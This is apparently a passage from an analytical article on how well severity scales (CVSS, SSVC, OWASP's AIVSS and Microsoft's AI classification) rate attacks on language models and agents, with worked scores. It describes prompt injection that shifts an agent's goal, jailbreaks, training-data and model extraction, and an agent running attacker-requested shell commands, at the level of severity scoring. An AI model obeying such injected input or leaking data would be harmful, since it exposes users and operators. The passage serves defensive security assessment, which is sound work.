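They then measured how much the ratings varied within each type of attack. For the two methods with numerical factors, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. CVSS and SSVC use categories, so they used entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of attacks with each value. H is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value, 0.54 if seven have one value and the eighth has another, and 1 if the attacks are split evenly between two values.

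| CVSS metric | Ratings of the 56 attacks |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network for 55 |
| Attack Complexity | A mixture of Low and High in every type |
| Privileges Required | None for most, Low for the others |
| User Interaction | None for 50, Required for 6 |
| Scope | The same for all eight attacks in four of the seven types |
| Confidentiality | High for all extraction and inference attacks, Low or None for the others |
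| Integrity | None for all extraction and inference attacks, High for most others |
| Availability | None for all 56 |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged only Attack Complexity suitable, and thought even that needed refinement. They concluded that all four methods are inadequate for attacks on language models because the factors vary too little to tell the attacks apart.

Five of the eight extraction attacks had a CVSS score of 6.8 and three scored 8.6, and the only metric that differed was Attack Complexity. An attack that recovers phone numbers a model has memorised scored 6.8, the same as one that works out the hidden prompt behind a model's answers. SSVC put all eight attacks in its most urgent category.

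However, all eight attacks recover training data, personal details or prompts. None copies a model, although the researchers' definition of extraction includes reconstructing a model's functionality. The results therefore don't show how CVSS would rank the theft of OpenAI's final layer against a distillation campaign.

The extraction scores may also be too high. The researchers justified the Changed scope partly by saying that attackers could use the extracted information against other systems. Under FIRST's definition, Scope depends on whether the attack itself crosses into another security authority, and extracting a model's own training data may not cross that boundary. With Scope Unchanged, the two scores become 5.9 and 7.5.

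### Does low variation make a scale invalid?

Low variation alone can't show that CVSS fails to distinguish attacks, because similar scores may reflect similar severity. Suppose an analyst collected eight SQL injection flaws that each let a stranger read an entire database. All eight would get the GLPI vector and a score of 7.5, so every metric would have an entropy of 0. Few people would take that as evidence that CVSS can't handle SQL injection.

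The grouping makes this result more likely. Mansour Bahar and Wazan sorted attacks by purpose and then measured variation inside each group, so attacks that steal data all harmed confidentiality. Across the groups, the final CVSS scores range from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). Attack Complexity has only two values, and a five-to-three split like the one for extraction has an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

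High variation would not prove that a scale works, either, because random ratings would also vary widely. The coefficient of variation can also be large just because the mean is small. Under OWASP's method, the extraction attacks' ratings varied most for harm to integrity and availability, at 49.6%. Every rating on those factors was 1 or 2 out of 10, so a one-point difference was large relative to the mean. Ratings for confidentiality, the harm that matters for these attacks, varied by less than 6%.

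The LLMs used as raters are another weakness. For one white-box jailbreak, GPT-4o's ratings gave a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical), Llama's gave 7.4 (High) and Perplexity's gave 5.9 (Medium). Llama's ratings gave the same 7.4 for seven of the eight attacks in that group. GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality as High for all eight, while the other two rated it None. Averaging these ratings gave Low, which none of them had chosen.

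The human review did not remove these problems and may have added one. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical ratings under OWASP's method, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed three of the numbers. That request affected what they were measuring. The arithmetic also contains errors, as two black-box jailbreaks have a published score of 7.2 but their published vector works out to 5.8.

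Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their approach on nine CVE records that people had already scored. The AI systems reproduced the whole CVSS vector for seven of them, but the records date from 2014 to 2019, so the systems may have seen the published scores in training. They reproduced all the SSVC values for only one of the nine, although SSVC required fewer judgements. The researchers attribute most of the differences to changes in the threats since the original assessments. That could explain a different rating of whether attackers still use a flaw, but it is less convincing for a different rating of how much control the flaw gives them.

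The attacks were also hard to score because they came from research papers and weren't tied to a product. CVSS scores a flaw in a product, where an analyst can find out who can reach the model and what the application does with its answers. Without those facts, the raters mostly assumed an online service open to anyone. They even rated white-box jailbreaks as network attacks, most of them requiring no privileges, although a white-box attacker already has the model's weights.

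A better test would be to give trained analysts descriptions of flaws in named products, have them score the flaws independently, and compare their ranking with separate evidence of harm. Disagreement between analysts would show that the definitions are unclear. Agreement on a ranking that did not match the harm would be much stronger evidence against CVSS than low entropy.

The study does show how coarse the scale is. When attacks share an access route and a kind of harm, CVSS has only a two-valued metric for all their other differences, including how often they succeed and how many queries they need. Mansour Bahar and Wazan recommend adding success rates and more levels of complexity, which makes sense even if one doubts their statistics.

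### Why a hospital assistant's risks all scored 7.5

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) replied that CVSS could still distinguish attacks if analysts scored an attacker's whole route through a system. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads medical records and calls outside tools. An attacker's goal could be to interfere with treatment, leak records or block access to them.

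For each goal they drew an attack-defence tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to the goal and the defences that obstruct them. They gave each step the CVSS exploitability score of a comparable CVE record. They used the score of the easiest step where an attacker can choose between steps, and the score of the hardest where the attacker needs several. They added the harm only once, at the goal.

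In prompt injection, for example, the attacker first needs control over what reaches the model, and the researchers listed five ways to get it.

| Way to control the prompt | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 |
| Steal a session key | 2.07 |

The easiest has an exploitability of 3.89, and so does writing the malicious prompt, so the whole route also has an exploitability of 3.89. Interfering with treatment counts as High harm to integrity, which adds 3.60 and brings the score to 7.5.

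Many other routes also scored 7.5, including stolen user sessions, leaks between users' sessions with the model, and the extraction of memorised records. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their own modelling choices. They assumed that no defences were in place, held Scope at Unchanged and gave each goal a single harm, rated High. Since 7.5 is the highest score possible under those rules, the shared scores are weak evidence against CVSS. Even so, scoring whole routes did not separate the attacks as the researchers had hoped.

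The scores did differ between defences. Making all five entry points harder to use lowered the exploitability score of prompt injection from 3.89 to 1.62, while adding only protections around the prompt lowered it to 2.22. If the harm stayed the same, the base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.3 with the first defence and to 5.9 with the second. Hardening a single entry point helped little, because an attacker could choose another.

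The researchers based these reductions on assumptions about each defence rather than on tests. They treated several protections, such as normalising unusual characters and separating instructions from data, as raising Attack Complexity from Low to High. A filter that stops a tenth of malicious prompts could get the same change as one that stops nearly all of them. The method is useful for finding the weakest point in a design, but not for choosing between filters.

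Nagaraja and Bahsi also identify behaviour that CVSS 3.1 cannot express directly. Examples include cost amplification, where an attacker sends prompts that are easy to write but expensive to answer; agent loops, where one request sets off a cycle of calls between an agent and its tools; and leakage between customers who share the same running model. The researchers had to approximate such attacks with the ordinary exploitability metrics, which gave different attacks similar values.

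This criticism is partly convincing. CVSS can record the loss of availability if a loop stops the assistant from answering clinicians. But as with model extraction, the score leaves out the number of queries, so an attack that needs one prompt and an attack that needs a million can both get 7.5. If the assistant keeps working but the hospital receives a huge bill, CVSS may have no harm to score, because it doesn't count monetary losses. Both limits also apply to ordinary software, but they matter more for a service when each answer is expensive to produce.

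### How far threat and environmental metrics help

These studies arguably rely too heavily on the base score, which CVSS's optional threat and environmental metrics are meant to refine. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave environmental weighting to future work, and the other two scoring exercises also use base metrics.

Threat metrics would not have separated the 56 attacks. They reflect whether an attack exists only in theory, has a working demonstration or is in real use. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated this under SSVC, more than 50 of the attacks had a demonstration and no sign of active use. CVSS 3.1 multiplies the score of such an attack by 0.94, which lowers 6.8 to 6.4 and 8.6 to 8.1 but keeps them in the same order. Threat metrics would help more with flaws in deployed products, because only a minority of those attract attackers.

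Environmental metrics can separate two attack routes that have the same base score. Suppose an emergency department sets its availability requirement to High because access to records is more important there than usual. CVSS 3.1 multiplies the availability constant by 1.5. The score for a route that blocks access rises from 7.5 to 9.3, since 6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 9.28 and CVSS rounds up. A route that leaks records stays at 7.5 if the confidentiality requirement is Medium. This gives the department a reason to deal with the route that blocks access first.

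That adjustment affects every route to the same harm equally, so three ways of leaking records would still get the same score. To separate them, the hospital must adjust the exploitability metrics to reflect its own defences. If it isolates each patient's session, it might rate a leak between sessions as High complexity, which lowers that route's score to 5.9. The scores for gradient descent can be adjusted in the same way. The owner of a photo album can score the harm as a wrongly sorted picture instead of a car crash, which gives 5.3 instead of 10.0.

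All of this depends on information the organisation may not have. A hospital that runs the assistant itself can check how it isolates sessions and limits queries, but one that buys it as a hosted service often has to rely on what the supplier says about both.

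## Do severity scales made for AI solve the problem?

Severity scales made for AI solve parts of the problem. OWASP's AIVSS adds facts about AI agents to a CVSS score, but its formula pushes most flaws towards the top of the scale and adds little for model extraction. Microsoft's severity classification rates model theft directly, but it covers only Microsoft's products and relies on information that outsiders lack. SSVC recommends an action instead of giving a score, so a team needs another way to rank flaws that call for the same action.

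### How AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score

AIVSS (AI Vulnerability Scoring System) is meant for agents, which are AI systems that plan and then act through tools such as email, databases or a command line. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw. For example, SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but in an agent that can also interpret the data and send emails, it could result in a competitor receiving the database.

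An assessor starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten "amplification factors" at 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | No outside access, or read-only tools | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Prompts directly drive tools and planning |
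| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can switch roles or cross between customers' data |
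| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed settings | The agent can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum, F, between 0 and 10. The rest of the calculation has two steps and uses the CVSS score, C.

- Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) = (10 − C) × (F / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (C + AARS) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

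The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, so anyone can reuse a published one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

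In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate results. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low). It rates autonomy at 0.5 and language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification at 1 each, for a sum of 6.5.

- AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981
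- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00 = 7.081, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on a patch. This makes sense for prompt injection, which no patch reliably stops.

Two of the inputs look wrong, however. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but FIRST counts only people other than the attacker. Changing the value to None would raise the CVSS score to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6. OWASP also gives self-modification a full 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. Under its rubric, only agents that can alter tools or control flow, or run code, get a 1, and those that can change only their own prompts or settings get 0.5. Using 0.5 and changing nothing else would lower the published AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.7, which is Medium.

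### The same weakness in a read-only assistant and in an agent

Suppose a shop's public assistant answers questions by having a model write SQL, which the application runs unchecked but with read-only permission. A stranger asks a question that makes the model write a query for every customer's records. This is a High loss of confidentiality, and the CVSS 4.0 score is 8.7 (High). The shop also has an agent that runs model-written shell commands on its server without approval. Through that agent, the stranger can read, change and delete everything on the server, and the score is 9.3 (Critical).

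The read-only assistant might get 1 for non-determinism and 0.5 each for language, opacity and persistence, for a total of 2.5. The agent might get 1 each for autonomy, tools, language, non-determinism and self-modification, and 0.5 each for context, opacity and persistence, for a total of 6.5. Both calculations use the default multipliers.

| Product | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AARS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
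| Read-only assistant | 8.7 (High) | 2.5 | 1.3 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.315 | 9.0 (Critical) |
| Agent with shell access | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.441 | 9.7 (Critical) |

Both flaws are Critical under AIVSS, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within one band as equivalent. AIVSS therefore doesn't separate them, even though the products differ in exactly the abilities it measures and CVSS alone had put the flaws in different bands. The factor ratings are debatable, but the flaw in the read-only assistant would stay High only with a factor sum of 1.5 or less.

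The agent's shell access also counts twice. It raises the CVSS score, because the attacker can damage integrity and availability, and it also raises the ratings for tools and self-modification. OWASP's own examples double-count too. In one, the flaw is that an agent's logs are missing, and OWASP gives opacity a 1 for the same reason.

### Why the scores cluster near the top

Rearranging the formula explains the clustering. If k stands for (F / 10) × threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is (1 − k) × C + k × 10, which is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. With a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multiplier, k is 0.63, so the CVSS score gets only 37% of the weight.

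AIVSS therefore inherits errors in the CVSS score but shrinks them. Correcting User Interaction in OWASP's example raised the CVSS score by 4.2 points and the AIVSS score by only 1.5. Real differences in severity shrink by the same proportion. Under CVSS, OWASP's ten examples include three Critical scores, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. This makes the influx of Critical reports that worried Spring and colleagues more likely.

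The formula can also give a harmless flaw a score above 0. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 in the shop's agent would get 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3 (Medium), and OWASP's procedure makes no exception for it. An assessor would presumably reject that result, but it shows that the formula partly scores the agent rather than the flaw.

Mitigation has the opposite problem. Strong mitigation multiplies a score by 0.67, which lowers the highest possible score from 10 to 6.7. If the shop ran its agent's commands in a well-tested sandbox, the flaw's score would fall from 9.7 to 6.5, well below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". OWASP never reduces a score by more than a third, on the grounds that some agentic risk always remains. But the factor also reduces the CVSS part of the score, and that reason doesn't apply there. And if the sandbox completely prevents the attack, 6.5 is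 far too high.

### Are the weights more than a judgement?

OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a step from 5 to 6 doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells users to rely on the bands and not to average scores across findings. But calculating each score already involves adding the ten factors, which assumes that long-term memory matters exactly as much as the power to run code, and that two partial ratings equal one full rating. OWASP gives no measurements to support either assumption.

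It describes the 0.67 limit as provisional and open to correction once organisations report how well their mitigations work. A December 2025 survey asked contributors to rank the ten risks, which does not test the weights. Contributors put goal manipulation among the three most severe, although OWASP's example of it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. A single example can't represent a whole category, so the mismatch doesn't refute the formula, but the survey hardly supports it.

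The best independent evidence on AIVSS concerns an older version, 0.5. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 48 threats against Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. One researcher scored the threats. Eight outside raters then each filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors for 15 threats from a sample of 25, and the researchers calculated severity bands from their answers. These bands matched the original ones in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

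The raters' agreement is encouraging, because the factors are vague enough that one might expect more disagreement. But the bands are wide, and only eight of the 48 threats reached High under any design the researchers considered, so raters could often agree without distinguishing much. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). The raters could also agree on a band that doesn't match the real harm.

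The result also does not carry over to version 0.8, because OWASP has changed the formula. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum with equal weight, then applied the multipliers. Aviv and colleagues gave one threat, the reuse of a payment authorisation, a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0.

- Version 0.5: (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3 (Medium)
- Version 0.8: 8.9 + (1.1 × 0.40 × 0.97) = 9.3 (Critical)

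The second figure assumes that the sum of the ten factors stays the same, although one of them changed between the versions. On that assumption, the threat moves up two bands with no change in the attack. The new formula is better in one respect, because the old one could lower a serious flaw's score just because the product had few agentic features.

### AIVSS and a copied model

AIVSS adds little to the scoring of model extraction when no agent is involved. The lender's logistic regression has no tools, memory or natural language, and it always gives the same answer to the same input. If all ten factors are 0, the AIVSS score equals the CVSS score. The CVSS 4.0 score would be 8.7 if the lender treats the three secret numbers as confidential and anyone can send queries.

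A chatbot would score higher than the lender's service for the wrong reasons. Its varying answers would add as much as a full point for non-determinism, although random variation, if anything, makes a model harder to copy. Like CVSS, the factors leave out the number of queries, the quality of the copy and the model's commercial value.

OWASP's ten core risks also do not include model extraction, and its standard report format requires one of the ten for every finding. An assessor would have to file the result under an ill-fitting category, such as access control violation.

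### How Microsoft rates its own AI flaws

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a classification that groups AI flaws by their consequences and gives each a severity label without calculating a score. The company's security response centre uses the classification to sort incoming reports, and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

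The current version has two security categories. "Inference manipulation" covers prompt injection and altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. "Inferential information disclosure" covers querying a model to learn about its training data, its design or weights, or other users' inputs.

Microsoft rates prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. If the victim has to do something, such as click, Microsoft rates it Important. If the attacker can only influence the model's text, Microsoft assigns no security severity.

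STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes an AI command injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that leaks information and requires user interaction. Microsoft rated it Important, and its CVSS 3.1 score is 7.1. An assessor could not use that score in AIVSS, because OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores. The same is true of the many other records that still have only a 3.1 vector.

Output injection has no row of its own. The supplier's note in the spreadsheet would probably count as prompt injection and be rated Important, because the attack needs the manager to ask a question first. A stranger's direct request to the shop's agent for a harmful command is harder to classify, because it harms the server and not necessarily another user. An ordinary class for remote code execution would fit that case better.

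Model theft gets much more attention in Microsoft's AI severity scale than in CVSS. Microsoft defines it as inferring or extracting a model's architecture or weights, and gives the example of making a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's answers. The rating depends on how secret the model is.

| Microsoft's data class | Model theft | Reconstruction of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential or Confidential | Critical | Important |
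| General | Important | Moderate |
| Public | Low | Low |

Microsoft takes these classes from its separate severity classification for online services. They partly reflect a model's value, which CVSS leaves out. However, an outside researcher can't know which class Microsoft has given a model, so only Microsoft can complete the assessment.

The table's priorities are also questionable. Stealing a confidential model is rated Critical, while reconstructing someone's confidential record from the training data is only Important. That order makes sense as a measure of Microsoft's own losses, but it may understate the harm to a person whose medical history is leaked.

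The labels are also coarse. Microsoft counts an inference attack only if the attacker reaches a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but sets no threshold. Recovering even a single layer of a confidential model, as Carlini and colleagues did, could arguably be Critical under Microsoft's definition. A distilled copy that behaves similarly but has quite different weights might not qualify at all, depending on how closely a copy must match the original to be "functionally equivalent".

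Microsoft leaves several things out:

- Extracting a service's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator, is not a vulnerability.
- Harmful or false content gets no severity rating. Microsoft only decides whether a report is in scope for investigation.
- Leaks that don't go through the model, for example from a badly configured storage account, fall under Microsoft's older definitions.
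- Poisoned training data and backdoors have no row, though Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws that it hasn't listed.

The first exclusion separates two attacks that got the same CVSS score in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's test. Under Microsoft's rules, recovering memorised phone numbers could be rated Important if the numbers are confidential, while recovering a system prompt would not count.

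### Taking a Copilot flaw through SSVC

CISA's version of the SSVC decision tree has four outcomes: Track (fix on the normal schedule), Track* (also fix on the normal schedule, but watch closely for changes), Attend (fix sooner than usual and tell supervisors) and Act (fix as soon as possible and involve senior leaders).

*CVE-2026-24307* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives CISA's answers for another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Copilot did not properly validate a type of input, so an outsider could obtain information over a network. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical).

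1. **Is anyone exploiting it?** CISA's answer is "none", meaning no known attacks and no public demonstration.
2. **Can attackers automate it?** No.
3. **How much does it give them?** "Total", which means full control of the software or disclosure of all its information.
4. **What would that do to the organisation and the public?** Each organisation has to answer this for itself.

For the last question, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reproduces a grid that combines whether the product is essential to the organisation's mission, supports it or hardly matters with whether harm to the public would be minimal, material or irreversible. A company that uses Copilot to support its work, with minimal harm to the public, gets a Medium rating. A hospital that considers Copilot essential gets High, whatever its answer on public harm.

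With "no" for automation and "total" for technical impact, the tree gives these outcomes:

| Exploitation | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Track | Attend | Act |

The company should therefore track the flaw, and the hospital should watch it closely. Both responses are much less urgent than the 9.3 score suggests, mainly because no one was known to be exploiting the flaw. If attacks began, the company would move to Attend and the hospital to Act, while the CVSS base score would stay the same. Customers have no patch to schedule for this flaw, though. Its record has the tag for exclusively hosted services, so Microsoft has to make the repair.

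SSVC can also give the shop's two products different outcomes. Suppose attackers are exploiting both flaws automatically and the shop rates the wider effect as Medium. The agent's flaw gives total control, so the outcome is Act. If the shop rates the flaw in its read-only assistant as partial, as CISA did for the GLPI database leak, the outcome is Attend. But the line between partial and total is unclear when an attacker can read everything but change nothing, and CISA changed its own rating for EchoLeak.

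When a prompt works only some of the time, the automation question is about as hard to answer as Attack Complexity is to score in CVSS 3.1, because an analyst has to decide how often an attack can fail and still count as reliably automated.

SSVC doesn't give teams a score they can use to rank flaws. Its decision tree has 36 combinations of answers but only four outcomes, so a company with 200 flaws marked Attend needs another way to choose which to fix first. The company also can't tell whether it has met a contract that requires repairs for everything scored 7.0 or higher. Losing the score matters less than it seems to, because small differences between CVSS scores mean little. OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends teams to use it alongside AIVSS.

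SSVC has the same gap as the CVE system for model extraction, because the lender's customers have nothing to fix. The lender could answer SSVC's questions for itself and rate its service as essential. But that rating reflects how much the lender depends on the service, and the service keeps running after someone copies the model.

### Who has to supply the inputs

The four approaches need information from different people, which often decides whether a team can use them at all.

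| Approach | What it rates | Who supplies the inputs | Output injection | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | Technical severity of a flaw | The CNA or another analyst | 8.7 for the read-only assistant, 9.3 for the agent | Scores the lost confidentiality, but not the number of queries or the model's value |
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS severity plus an agent's abilities | Someone who knows the agent's tools, memory and logs | 9.0 and 9.7 | Equals the CVSS score if all factors are 0; no category for it |
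| Microsoft's classification | Consequences of flaws in Microsoft's AI products | Microsoft, including the data class | No separate row; Critical or Important when it fits prompt injection | Critical, Important or Low, depending on the model's secrecy |
| SSVC (CISA's tree) | Urgency of a response | CISA or another analyst for three answers, each organisation for the last | Attend and Act in the example above | No action for customers to schedule |

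An organization that builds its own agent can rate all ten AIVSS factors, and the list can help it find permissions to remove even if it ignores the final score. A customer of a hosted agent usually can't see the agent's logs or memory settings. For model extraction, other suppliers could easily adopt Microsoft's question about how secret the model is, but they would still need to decide how close a copy must be to count as theft.
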